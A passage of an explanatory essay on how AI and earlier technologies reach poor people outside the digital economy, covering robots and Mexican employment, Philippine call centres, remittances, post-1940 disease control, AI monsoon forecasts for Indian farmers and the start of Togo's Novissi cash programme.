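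The optimistic view depends on AI speeding up the slow steps and on governments letting supplies cross borders. A model that finds a copper deposit in a week saves little time if the permits and digging still take 15 years. Rice almost tripled in price in 2008 without any real shortage because exporting countries restricted sales abroad. Demand, by contrast, can jump within months, as it did for memory chips. Both camps could therefore be right, with several years of expensive energy and minerals before new mines, power stations and seeds bring prices down. Poor households, which have the least savings, would then have to get through the high prices before the benefits arrived.

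### Can a growing economy make the poor poorer?

Growth in the world economy can make poor people worse off, although it is often argued that they can only fall behind others. Suppose a family spends half its budget on grain and sells none. Richer buyers push the price of grain up by 40%, while the family's own income rises by 5%. By Deaton's rule, the family loses about 20% to the higher price (half of 40%), so even with the extra income it is roughly 15% poorer.

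The Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people, may be the worst real example. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that the supply of rice was only 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no comparable famine. Military spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and rice prices rose with them, but farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. Some historians think the harvest was much worse than the official figures Sen relied on, so the boom may have contributed less to the famine, but they do not dispute that labourers could not afford rice that better-paid people could.

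Growth usually also raises demand for what poor people sell, including their labour, so many families can earn more even as food prices rise. Whether a family keeps up depends on how much of its budget goes on food and how fast its income rises. If a family spends half its budget on food and sells none, its income has to rise at least half as fast as the price of food. A programmer in Bangalore can easily manage that, but a landless labourer in a district where nobody is hiring may not.

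## Factory robots, call centres and money sent home

Machines in one country can affect hiring in a poor district of another. During the first industrial revolution, mechanised textile mills in Britain destroyed jobs from India to Morocco, and most of the people who lost those jobs had never seen a power loom. In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) tested whether American robots have had a similar effect on Mexico.

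### American robots and Mexican jobs

Mexico sends more than 80% of its exports to the United States. Many come from maquiladoras, factories that import parts without paying tariffs, assemble them and ship the finished goods back across the border. By 2002 maquiladoras employed 28% of Mexico's manufacturing workers. Industrial robots are good at assembly, so an American company that can buy them cheaply has less reason to send the work to Mexico. It may close a Mexican plant or, less visibly, decide not to open one.

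In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) looked for this effect in 1,805 local areas of Mexico between 1990 and 2015. No records show which robots compete with which workers, so Faber estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had in 1990. Suppose American electronics makers install 10,000 robots, and electronics imports from Mexico equal 5% of American electronics output. Faber would count 500 of those robots as competing with Mexican workers. If 100,000 Mexicans make electronics for export, there are 5 competing robots per thousand export workers. A town where a fifth of all workers make electronics for export would get an exposure of 1 robot per thousand workers, and a town with no export factories would get 0.

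American companies might have bought robots because Mexican workers had become scarce, so changes in Mexico could have caused the robot purchases rather than resulted from them. To guard against this, Faber used robot purchases in nine European countries, which buy little from Mexico, to predict American purchases.

Each point of exposure lowered the growth of an area's employment rate by 0.58 percentage points a decade. Average exposure was 0.3, so over 25 years the average area's employment rate grew 0.43 points less than it otherwise would have. That left Mexico with about 270,000 fewer jobs, slightly more than one for every robot installed in the United States. Machine operators with little schooling lost the most, and men lost more than women. Faber found that the whole effect came after 2000, with none in the 1990s, when robots were few and crude.

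The 270,000 figure is rough. Statistical error alone means it could be anywhere from about 140,000 to 400,000, and it also depends on the assumption that cheaper goods created few new jobs elsewhere in Mexico.

Artuc and colleagues agree with Faber about exports but not about jobs. They found that one more robot per thousand American workers left a Mexican area's exports per worker 6.7% lower than they would have been. The increase between 2004 and 2014 was about half that, so the loss was around 3%, in a decade when exports per worker more than doubled. They found no effect on the total number of people in wage jobs. Manufacturing employment fell where robots could do many of the local jobs, but by their estimates it rose where robots could do fewer than about a fifth of them. Firms there may have responded to competition by investing, and some could buy cheaper American parts and materials.

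The studies probably disagree about jobs mainly because they measure exposure differently. Artuc and colleagues weight each industry by its share of an area's exports, whereas Faber uses its share of the area's workers. If two towns export only car parts, Artuc and colleagues give them the same exposure, even if the car-parts plants employ 20% of workers in one town and 1% in the other. Their measure works well for studying exports but makes an effect on total employment hard to detect. Their sample was also small. They calculate that they would have needed about 1,000 more local areas to detect an effect as large as the one they found for robots installed in Mexico itself. Their result is therefore weak evidence that American robots did not reduce employment.

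Faber's estimate may be too high, though. Artuc and colleagues cite research finding that a fifteenfold rise in imports from China lowered Mexico's manufacturing employment rate by only 0.19 percentage points. It would be surprising if American robots had done more than twice as much damage.

Mexico may also be unusual in depending so heavily on one customer. Dijkstra and Wacker (2025), in *Robots, shoring patterns, and employment*, studied 15 manufacturing industries in 35 countries over the decade to 2018. Industries that adopted robots grew and bought more from domestic and foreign suppliers in roughly equal proportion, so on average robots did not bring work home from abroad. This finding is a correlation, and some places may still have lost work, since a supplier in one country can lose an order to a supplier in another.

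None of these studies measures the loss to the households furthest from the factory. Only 251 of Faber's 1,805 areas had any maquiladora workers in 1990. An area with none counts as unexposed, even if its young people had expected to find work in Tijuana. Faber found signs that the working-age population grew more slowly in exposed areas, perhaps because fewer people moved there, although the result disappeared in the strictest test. If fewer people did move there, some of the lost wages would have gone to families in villages that the study treats as unaffected.

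### Call centres in the Philippines, India and Kenya

Factory robots compete with assembly workers, while today's AI competes more directly with people who answer customers' questions. Call-centre workers are part of the digital economy, but the parents they send money to and the drivers who take them home after night shifts may not be.

The best figures come from the Philippines. Its outsourcing industry, which does office work and customer service for foreign companies, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, roughly 4% of the country's workers. Contact centres and related services added about 60,000 jobs that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Employment in one of the industries most exposed to AI was therefore still growing three years after ChatGPT's release.

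The industry was growing more slowly, however. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that employment rose by 8.2% in 2023 and at about half that rate in 2025. In July 2026 the industry's trade association, IBPAP (2026), lowered its forecasts for 2028.

| Philippine outsourcing industry | Jobs | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, industry count | 1.89 million | $40 billion |
| 2028, slower-growth forecast | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion |
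| 2028, faster-growth forecast | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion |
| 2028, target set in 2022 | 2.5 million | $59 billion |

Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) describes the slower scenario, in which revenue rises while employment falls slightly, making revenue per worker about 10% higher than in 2025. Even this forecast implies a loss of only 40,000 jobs in three years, but hundreds of thousands of jobs the industry once expected would never be created.

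The totals do not measure how much of the slowdown is due to AI. Companies can cut some jobs while adding others, and they might have hired more people without AI. The Straits Times also cites American proposals to keep call centres in the United States, which could discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines even before any rule takes effect. The 2022 target may also have been too high.

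The headcount may also include people who have no work. Philippine employers can put staff on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports allegations that one American company, TTEC, did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers after a client ended its contract. If the industry counts such people as employed, its figures will be slow to show a fall in work.

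AI can reduce or increase employment in a call centre, depending on how much new business it brings in. In one study cited by The Straits Times, customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most. At that rate, a company with the same number of calls would need 13% fewer workers. It would need 15% more calls to keep them all, and might win those calls by lowering its price. But a system that handles the whole call needs no worker, and lowering the price of Filipino labour would do little to win those calls back.

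For India, the recent evidence is mostly forecasts rather than counts of lost jobs. Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026) reports that the industry association Nasscom expects AI to reduce the need for people to handle routine calls, and expects revenue to grow without a matching rise in headcount. It also reports that some clients are taking work back in-house because AI has narrowed the advantage of cheap labour. IANS's *India’s IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026) reports a forecast of two more years of slow revenue growth, partly because of AI. In 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, but its chief executive blamed mismatched skills and denied that AI was the reason.

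The evidence from Kenya is anecdotal. As early as 2023, Kenyans who made a living writing essays for foreign students told journalists that ChatGPT had taken much of their work. These freelancers had no employer to announce a layoff, so the loss would not have appeared in any industry headcount.

Most outsourcing jobs are in cities and go to well-educated people, which limits how many rural families have a relative in one. But companies have begun opening offices further out. Genpact's newest Philippine site is on the island of Bohol, about 630 kilometres from Manila. If AI stops that expansion, the first people to lose will be school-leavers in the provinces who would otherwise have been hired, and their families' incomes will stay the same instead of rising.

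### When a relative's pay falls by half

The World Bank put remittances to low- and middle-income countries at $685 billion in 2024. Remittances equalled about 45% of national income in Tajikistan, 38% in Tonga and 27% in Nicaragua. These figures cover only recorded transfers between countries, so they leave out money from relatives working in the same country, which is more common.

A family's loss depends on how much of its income comes from the relative and how far the payments fall:

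*Loss of income = share of income from remittances × percentage fall in remittances*

A 50% pay cut can stop a worker's remittances completely. Suppose a farming couple in the Philippines earns $150 a month in cash from selling vegetables and working on other people's land. Their daughter earns $400 a month at a call centre in Cebu, spends $300 on rent, food and transport, and sends them the other $100, which is 40% of their $250 cash income. Then her pay falls to $200. If she halves what she sends, her parents lose 20% of their cash income. But even if she manages to live on $200, she has nothing left to send, and they lose 40%.

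The loss is a smaller share of the family's income when its own crops are counted. If it also grows food worth $100 a month, its total income was $350, and losing the whole remittance cuts that by 29%. The family still has the food, but food cannot pay school fees or buy medicine. The couple have also lost someone to ask for help after a bad harvest. Access to that kind of help was the main benefit that M-Pesa brought to Kenyan households.

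Migrants have usually protected their families better than this example suggests. Recorded remittances to poorer countries fell by only about 5% in 2009, during the financial crisis. In 2020 the World Bank forecast a 20% fall, but the first full estimate showed a fall of less than 2%. Many migrants cut their own spending, drew on savings or kept working in jobs that lockdowns did not stop. Part of the apparent resilience arose because people who had carried cash home began sending it through banks and phones, where statisticians could count it. Savings that cover a bad year would also not last if a migrant lost work permanently.

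AI threatens some remittances much more than others. Tajik men on Russian building sites and Nepali guards in the Gulf do work that software alone cannot take over. For now, their pay depends on construction, oil prices and immigration rules. A family whose money comes from a call-centre worker or a bookkeeper is far more exposed to AI, even if it lives in the same kind of village and uses computers just as little.

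### The route through the garment factory

Automation could also stop poor countries from gaining factory jobs in the first place. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* warns that this could close the route by which most poor countries have grown richer. Britain's industrial revolution began with textiles, and almost every country that industrialised successfully after it started the same way. Clothing factories need simple machines and many workers, and even a badly paid factory job can appeal to someone who would otherwise be a subsistence farmer. Countries then move on to more complicated products. Later starters have done this faster, because they could import machines and expertise and sell to customers who were already rich. South Korea grew faster than Japan had, and China faster than South Korea.

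This route works only while rich customers have a use for cheap labour. The Argument predicts that if robots could sew more cheaply than people, robots would take the whole market, because shoppers do not care who made their socks. European printers abandoned Indian indigo for similar reasons.

Low wages protect export jobs from robots less than they protect a barber's job, because a robot can make exported goods near the customer. Suppose a factory in Bangladesh pays 50 cents to have a shirt sewn, and freight, tariffs and the cost of ordering months in advance add another 80 cents. A robot in Ohio is cheaper if it can sew the shirt for less than $1.30, while a robot in Bangladesh would have to do it for less than 50 cents. According to Faber, installing a robot and adapting it to its task adds 40% to 150% to its price, and engineers who can do this are easier to find in rich countries, which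 is another reason to expect the robots there.

Villages have a large stake in these factories. Bangladesh's garment industry employs about four million people, many of them women from the countryside. The economists Rachel Heath and Mushfiq Mobarak found that girls in villages near the factories stayed in school longer and married later. In Mexico, however, new export plants drew some teenagers out of school and into work.

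So far, sewing has been hard to automate because cloth stretches and folds. The robots in Faber's study worked mainly in industries such as cars and electronics, which handle rigid parts. Faber cites two highly automated Adidas shoe factories, in Germany and the United States, which employed about 160 people, compared with more than 1,000 at a typical Asian factory. By 2020 Adidas had closed both and was moving some of the technology to its suppliers in Asia.

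A common reply to the pessimists is that few of the poorest countries were on this route anyway. Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa export mainly minerals, oil and crops, and in many of them manufacturing employs fewer than one worker in ten. The economist Dani Rodrik has shown that factory employment in recent decades has peaked at a lower level and a lower income than in countries that industrialised earlier. Ethiopia tried to follow Bangladesh by building industrial parks for foreign clothing companies. In January 2022 the United States withdrew the country's duty-free access because of the war in Tigray, and major buyers left for reasons unrelated to robots.

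The reply is convincing about the next few years, since people can't lose factory jobs that never came, but less so about the next thirty. If income per person starts at $1,000 and grows by 5% a year, as it might with successful industrialisation, it reaches about $4,300 after 30 years. At 2% it reaches only $1,800. A family in the slower country might never see its income fall, and so seem insulated from AI, yet by then its income would be less than half what it could have been without AI. How likely that is depends on whether Malawi or Burundi would otherwise have industrialised, and their record so far gives limited grounds for confidence. The Argument also allows that cheap AI could help poor countries build industries for their own customers, although it is not optimistic.

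### More demand for migrants, or less?

Migration is another way out of poverty, and people disagree about whether AI would make it easier or harder. The Argument expects it to become harder. The most persuasive case for admitting foreign workers is that the economy needs them, and that case weakens if machines do the work. Voters have rarely been willing to pay benefits to foreigners who have no jobs.

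The opposite forecast is that AI would at first raise demand for migrants. It would automate office work before building work, and people who got rich from it would want bigger houses. Companies and governments would need builders for power stations, data centres and roads. Until robots could do these jobs, manual workers' wages would rise, and rich countries would have a reason to let more workers in. The Argument itself notes that Donald Trump's administration, which generally opposes immigration, has increased the number of visas for temporary workers.

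A weakness of the forecast is that laid-off office workers would also need jobs. Some would become roofers or carers, and others would vote against admitting foreign workers who would compete with them. The result depends on whether construction spending grows faster than the number of local people looking for manual work, and nobody can yet measure either. Villages that send workers to the Gulf seem better placed than those that send them to the United States, because Gulf citizens rarely take building jobs and a rise in construction there would probably still mean hiring foreigners. In the United States, a Guatemalan roofer might have to compete with a former insurance clerk who doesn't need a visa.

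### Work without an employer or a foreign customer

The claim that people are insulated from AI's effects is strongest for those who work for themselves and sell nothing abroad. A subsistence farmer has no wage to lose and needs no customers. More than half of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, and although many of them sell some crops or do paid work, AI could not quickly put them all out of a job. Barbers and motorcycle-taxi drivers are also protected, because their low pay makes it less worthwhile to replace them with robots and their services can't be imported. The Mexican studies offer some support too, since American robots had only a modest effect on Mexico even though its factories did much the same work.

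Local services are still vulnerable because they depend on customers who earn money elsewhere. They also attract people who have lost other jobs. Artuc and colleagues found that when Mexican companies installed their own robots, fewer people had wage jobs and a larger share of workers were self-employed, day labourers or unpaid family helpers, but there was no clear fall in total employment. In a country with little unemployment insurance, someone who loses a factory job often has to start selling snacks or driving a taxi.

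This crowding can hurt people whose work no machine can do. In a hypothetical town, 200 factory workers each earn $200 a month and spend half of it with 200 local vendors and drivers, who receive $100 each. If the factory lays off 50 workers and they all become vendors or drivers, the remaining 150 factory workers spend $15,000 a month, which 250 people now share, so each gets $60. Cutting a quarter of the factory's jobs has lowered vendors' and drivers' earnings by 40%. The true fall might be smaller if some of the 50 left town or found other work.

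Some workers who lost city jobs would go back to their villages. When India locked down in 2020, millions of migrant workers returned home, and farming's share of employment rose from about 43% before the pandemic to 46%. A family with land can feed a son who has lost his city job, but he adds little to what the land produces and no longer sends the money that paid for fertilizer.

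## Disease control after 1940 and AI monsoon forecasts in India

People can gain from a new technology they never use. Between 1940 and 1980, life expectancy in poor countries rose by about 20 years, largely because of drugs and chemicals that a few laboratories in Europe and America had developed. Most of the villagers who benefited did not have to buy or operate anything, because somebody came to spray the house or give an injection.

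### Penicillin, DDT and the fall in deaths

Before 1940, few drugs worked against the infections that killed most people in poor countries. According to *Disease and Development* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2007), governments could control malaria by draining swamps, but this was expensive and colonial authorities were reluctant to pay for it.

Several cheap remedies then appeared within about ten years. In 1939 the Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered that DDT, a compound first made in 1874, kills insects. For up to six months after it is sprayed on a wall, it kills mosquitoes that land there. Allied armies first used penicillin on a large scale in 1943, and it was widely available to civilians by the early 1950s. Streptomycin, discovered in 1944, gave doctors a cure for tuberculosis, then the world's leading cause of death. By 1950 most of the new products were available in almost every country.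 That is an adoption lag of about a decade, compared with an average of more than 40 years for the technologies Comin and Mestieri studied.

| Average life expectancy at birth | 1900 | 1940 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that were poor in 1940 | 29 | 41 | 62 |
| Countries that were middle-income in 1940 | 37 | 51 | 70 |
| Countries that were rich in 1940 | 49 | 65 | 74 |

The gap in life expectancy between rich and poor countries widened from about 21 years in 1900 to 24 in 1940, then halved over the next four decades. These figures come from 47 countries, none in Africa, which has no reliable records for 1940. Life expectancy in Africa also rose, by more than 13 years between the early 1950s and the late 1980s.

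### Did better health make countries richer?

Acemoglu and Johnson wanted to know whether longer lives had also raised incomes. A simple comparison of countries can't answer this, because a government that manages the economy well probably runs better clinics too. They therefore built a measure called predicted mortality, which ignores anything a country did for itself:

*Predicted mortality = the sum, over 15 infectious diseases, of the country's 1940 death rate from each disease, counted as zero once a worldwide breakthrough against that disease has occurred*

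Suppose that in 1940 tuberculosis, pneumonia and malaria together killed 600 people per 100,000 each year in one country and 60 in another. All three diseases had breakthroughs in the 1940s, so predicted mortality falls by 600 in the first country and by 60 in the second, whether or not either country used the new medicines. If the medicines raised life expectancy, it should have risen more in the first country.

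The average fall in predicted mortality, 470 deaths per 100,000, was associated with a rise in life expectancy of about 21%, or 10.5 years, which is almost two thirds of the actual increase between 1940 and 1980. Countries with the most to gain from the breakthroughs had not been improving unusually fast before 1940, so an older trend is unlikely to explain the result.

Incomes did not rise with life expectancy. Acemoglu and Johnson estimated that when breakthroughs in disease control raised a country's life expectancy by 1%, its population grew by an extra 1.7% and its total output by only about 0.3%, a figure too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They estimated that income per person was 1.3% lower than it would otherwise have been. They attribute this to more people sharing the same farmland and machinery, at least until investment caught up.

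Average income in poor countries still more than doubled between 1940 and 1980, but Acemoglu and Johnson argue that it would have grown faster if fewer people had survived. They estimate that a rise in life expectancy from 40 to 60 would have left income per person about 40% lower than otherwise, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 60%. They acknowledge that a standard growth model produces an effect this large only if land accounts for about a third of national income, which is high even for a farming country.

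*Disease and Development Revisited* (Bloom, Canning and Fink, 2013) raises the main objection. Countries where people were already healthy in 1940 had less room to improve, and they also grew faster afterwards. One plausible reason is that healthy children become more productive adults, so a country's growth in 1960 depends partly on how healthy its children were in 1940. If so, comparing health gains with growth would make the gains look harmful even if good health helped every country.

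When Bloom and colleagues added life expectancy in 1940 to the analysis, the association between health gains and growth became positive. They don't claim that this proves health caused growth, since healthy countries may also have had better schools. Their more damaging finding is that, with this addition, predicted mortality no longer predicted gains in life expectancy. It scored 0.14 on a standard test of whether such a measure is strong enough to use, and economists usually want at least 10. The correlation between a country's life expectancy in 1940 and its later gain was −0.97, so it is hard to separate the two with these data.

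Acemoglu and Johnson (2014), in a reply also called *Disease and Development*, tried to get round this by using life expectancy in 1900 instead. The effect on income up to 1980 then shrank from −1.3% to −0.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the effect up to 2000 stayed negative, at −0.9%. They also allowed for the benefits of health found in studies of individual workers, but this did not make the estimates positive. According to those studies, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 would increase income by about 15% in the long run, or 25% at most.

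The evidence that longer lives made people poorer is therefore weak, but nobody has shown from this episode that longer lives made people much richer. Income is also a poor measure of what happened. If a child who would have died of pneumonia grows up to farm a share of her parents' land, income per person may fall, but her family would not consider themselves worse off. A study of how AI affects offline people could be misleading in the same way if it measured only incomes.

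### What it took to deliver the medicines

Cheap products still needed people to deliver them. To control malaria with DDT, teams had to spray the inside of every house in a district, usually twice a year. The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, organised much of this work. Before them, the League of Nations had mostly watched for epidemics that might spread to the West. Between 1948 and 1951 an international campaign vaccinated about 14 million people against tuberculosis in more than 20 countries.

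The campaign against yaws reached people particularly far from the main roads. Yaws is a disfiguring bacterial infection that mainly affects children in remote tropical villages, and a single injection of long-acting penicillin cures it. Between 1952 and 1964, WHO and UNICEF helped 46 countries examine about 300 million people and treat 50 million of them. Cases fell by around 95%.

These gains last only as long as someone funds the work. Sri Lanka had almost 3 million cases of malaria in 1946 and only 17 in 1963. It then cut back on spraying, and more than half a million people caught the disease in 1968 and 1969. Some mosquitoes had also become resistant to DDT. Yaws also came back in several countries after health workers stopped looking for cases.

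For the cheapest campaigns, staff and organisation were usually harder to find than money. The final drive against smallpox, which ended in 1977, cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid roughly two thirds of it. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the demographer Samuel Preston, who wrote that medical breakthroughs would spread to all countries "where the means for implementation existed". WHO judged that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacked those means. Mosquitoes also spread malaria much more intensely there. WHO left most of the region out of the malaria eradication programme it began in 1955, so the people who most needed the new insecticide were among the last to benefit.

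Donors can also withdraw funding for products that work as well as before and cost no more. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, which had paid for bed nets and HIV treatment in much of Africa.

### How India forecast the 2025 monsoon

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-generated forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers by text message, and the state of Odisha reached nearly a million more with recorded voice messages. The figures come from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, an account by the team that chose the forecasting models. The ministry used the AI and the farmers only received its forecasts, so the effect on them was indirect.

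The start of the rains matters because many Indian farmers have no irrigation. If they sow after the first showers and a dry spell follows, the seedlings may die. If they wait too long, the season may be too short for the most profitable crops. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) already issued a long-range forecast of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, the southern state it normally reaches first, but the date there is a poor guide to when rain will reach the rest of the country.

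The Chicago team and its partners tested seven weather models on nearly 60 past monsoons and picked Google's NeuralGCM and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS. NeuralGCM combines equations from physics with a neural network, and AIFS is trained entirely on past weather data. Both predict rainfall, but a farmer needs to know whether the rain will continue. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the monsoon's onset as the start of the first five-day wet spell that brings a normal amount of rain for the area and is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within the next month. No AI model could reliably predict rainfall far enough ahead to rule out that dry spell.

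The team therefore combined the models with 124 years of rain-gauge records. From these they calculated what a sensible farmer would expect without any forecast, given that the rains had not yet come:

*Chance that the rains start next week = share of past years in which they started in that week ÷ share of past years in which they had not started by now*

In one part of central India, the rains start after 26 June in about 21% of years, including 9% in which they start within the following week. For a farmer still waiting on 26 June, the chance that the rains start in the coming week is therefore 9 ÷ 21, or about 42%.

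More than a week ahead, the AI models on their own were not reliably better than the farmer's expectation, so sending out their raw forecasts could have left some farmers worse informed. Aitken and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the AI forecasts with the records. It relies more on the AI for the coming week and more on the records for later weeks. It also gives less weight to a predicted wet spell at a time of year when early rain is often followed by drought. The model produces probabilities, such as a 40% chance that the rains will start in the second week from now.

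The blended forecast was modestly better than the farmer's expectation. For 2000 to 2024, its Brier score, a measure of error that averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, was about 15% lower one week ahead. This advantage shrank with each further week, though some remained at four weeks. The improvement was smaller for 1965 to 1978, years that were outside the AI models' training data but for which weather data are also poorer.

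The 2025 season was a good test because it was unusual. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and farmers further north might have expected it soon. From 29 May it stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the dry period, and their error was about 20% lower than a fixed calendar of past dates would have given. Much of that advantage came from the calendar doing worse than usual, since the blended forecast was about as accurate as in a typical year.

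### Less than a year from model to text message

Google published NeuralGCM in *Nature* in July 2024, and AIFS began regular operation in early 2025. Forecasts for farmers began in May 2025, about ten months after NeuralGCM was published and three months after AIFS launched. By comparison, the internet took an average of six years to reach a country.

The forecasts spread so fast because almost everything else was already in place. Both models were free to use and could run on a desktop computer. The ministry had millions of farmers' phone numbers and a system for texting them, and the IMD had its rain gauges. The non-profit Precision Development did some of the remaining work by testing the wording with farmers. Foreign donors, including the Gates Foundation, paid for part of the project. Aitken and colleagues found that the blended forecast lost little accuracy when they gave it fewer years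 of data, so a country with fewer weather records could probably use the same method, though it would have more trouble without a list of its farmers' phone numbers.

The figure of 38 million also overstates how many farmers received useful warning. Everyone within a square about 200 kilometres across got the same forecast. In seven of these squares, the rains had already started, by the team's own definition, before the first message went out. Farmers without a phone had to rely on someone else to pass on the forecast. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who planted more profitable crops because of the forecast, told the Chicago team that he had shared it with his neighbours.

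The government reported that between 31% and 52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing*. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how many would have done so anyway. The economist Michael Kremer, who helps lead the project, expects farmers to gain more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. Although this is only a projection, it is plausible because texts are so cheap.

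### The drought of 2026

In May 2026 the IMD launched its own AI forecast of the monsoon's progress. It covers 3,196 blocks, the subdivisions of Indian districts, in 15 states and one other territory, so it is far more local than the squares used in 2025. Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports that the department updates the forecast every Wednesday, looks up to four weeks ahead and puts the typical error at about four days. The agriculture ministry was to pass the forecasts on to farmers. No figures seem to have been published yet on how many farmers received them or how accurate they were.

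The season began with a conspicuous error in a forecast separate from the new system. In mid-May the IMD predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, according to *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). The monsoon arrived about five days after the end of the forecast's stated four-day margin, as Deccan Chronicle's *DC Edit* (2026) pointed out. A farmer who hears that "the forecast" was wrong may not distinguish between two forecasts from the same department.

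The monsoon then ended with 13% less rain than normal, a mild drought. *Monsoon-2026* (Sharma, 2026) lists a long dry break in August among the causes. Even a perfect forecast of when the rains would start would not have warned farmers about that break, and most had sown their crops by then. Saha and colleagues describe weak local advice and a lack of irrigation as threats to the pulses and oilseeds that many small farmers grow. A forecast can help these farmers choose a safer crop, but it can't replace irrigation.

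### What farmers in Telangana did with a forecast

The best evidence that farmers act on such forecasts comes from a randomized trial in Telangana, a southern state where the average farm is one hectare and the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. The trial used a forecast from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, not the 2025 forecasts. The Potsdam forecast predicts the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that this forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years and would have been right in about 73% of the past fifty.

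The researchers randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. In the first group of 100 villages, 497 households received the forecast. Households in the second group received insurance linked to the monsoon, and those in the third received neither.

Whether a forecast was good news depended on what the farmer had expected. A forecast that pointed to rain in mid-June meant a longer season than expected for a farmer who had expected rain in late June, but a shorter one for a neighbour who had expected it in early June. Burlig, Jina and colleagues found in *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* that farmers who got good news planted more land and spent more on inputs, and that some of them earned higher profits. An earlier version of the paper reported that farmers who got bad news substantially reduced the land they planted and cut some of their spending. Because the two groups responded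 in opposite directions, an average across all the farmers would have hidden much of the effect.

Farmers can gain by planting less. Suppose it costs $100 to plant a field, which then brings in $250 in a long season and $40 in a short one, and each is equally likely. The farmer could instead leave the field empty and earn $30 in town. Without a forecast, planting is the better choice, with an average profit of $45. With a forecast that is right 73% of the time, the farmer could plant when it predicts a long season and work in town when it predicts a short one, which would raise the average to about $62. About one in four forecasts of a short season would still be wrong, and the farmer would then earn $30 in town when planting would have made a profit of $150.

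Insurance, by contrast, encouraged optimistic farmers to invest more but did not help them decide when investment was wise, according to the University of Chicago's summary of the results. The trial supports the idea behind the 2025 programme, but the 2025 messages gave farmers at most four weeks' notice, compared with about 40 days in the trial. Some farmers had probably bought their seed by the time the messages arrived.

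### Which products of AI could travel this way?

One organisation could deliver DDT, the smallpox vaccine or the monsoon texts to everybody in a district without examining each person first. A sprayer did not need to know who in the house had malaria. Products of AI that can be delivered in this way could reach people outside the digital economy soon after they exist, provided somebody pays for the delivery.

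Vaccines and single-dose drugs that health workers can give to a whole village fit the pattern best. A better tuberculosis drug would be harder to get to patients. Somebody has to diagnose them first and then maintain the supply, since treatment now usually takes several drugs over months. A shorter treatment would remove part of that difficulty, so it matters both what kind of drug AI helps to find and how soon.

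Seeds can spread without any organisation. In 2009 India released Swarna-Sub1, a rice that survives about two weeks under water, and farmers who grow it can keep part of the harvest as seed or give some to a neighbour. But farmers who grow hybrid maize have to buy new seed every year, because the yield drops if they replant the grain. If AI helps breeders produce a better hybrid, a family without cash or credit may never plant it.

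Diagnostic tools are more likely to be held back by the lack of something else they depend on, such as treatment. Finding a breast tumour early does little for a woman whose country has no working radiotherapy machine.

One candidate malaria vaccine shows how AI could help people outside the digital economy, and that they would probably have to wait for it. Scientists at Oxford and elsewhere used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to help determine the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein the malaria parasite needs to reproduce inside a mosquito. A vaccine based on this protein would make mosquitoes that bit a vaccinated person less likely to infect anyone else, because they would swallow antibodies with the blood. It would not stop the vaccinated person from catching malaria, so nearly all the benefit would go to neighbours, including those who had never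 seen a health worker.

By 2024, vaccines containing parts of this protein had reached only phase 1 trials, which test safety and immune response in small groups of adults. Researchers had designed those vaccines before AlphaFold helped complete the protein's structure, so AlphaFold's contribution would come in later ones. No vaccine of this kind had yet been shown to reduce malaria in a village.

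The later stages take years, even for a vaccine that works. R21, the cheaper of the two malaria vaccines now in use, entered human trials in about 2015. WHO recommended it in 2023, and countries began giving it routinely in 2024. AI may shorten the design of the next vaccine from years to weeks, but a trial still has to run through whole malaria seasons so researchers can see which children fall ill. R21 also requires four doses, the last about a year after the third, so health workers have to reach each child four times.

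## Togo's cash payments and the reach of the state

India could send the same monsoon forecast to every farmer in a district, but a government that gives out money usually has to choose who gets it. In 2020 and 2021 Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used machine learning to choose recipients for a cash programme called Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewe). Villagers could join with a basic phone and did not need to know that AI was involved.

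*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how Togo's government launched the Novissi cash payments in April 2020, after a Covid-19 lockdown had stopped many people from working. The government had no record of who was poor, because the last census, in 2011, had not collected data on wealth. In the first phase it used the electoral roll, which listed each voter's home area and occupation, and no machine learning. It identified informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, such as street vendors and taxi drivers, and each month for three months paid women $22.50 and men $20. About 510,000 people received money, but few were among the rural poor.

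### How the rural programme worked

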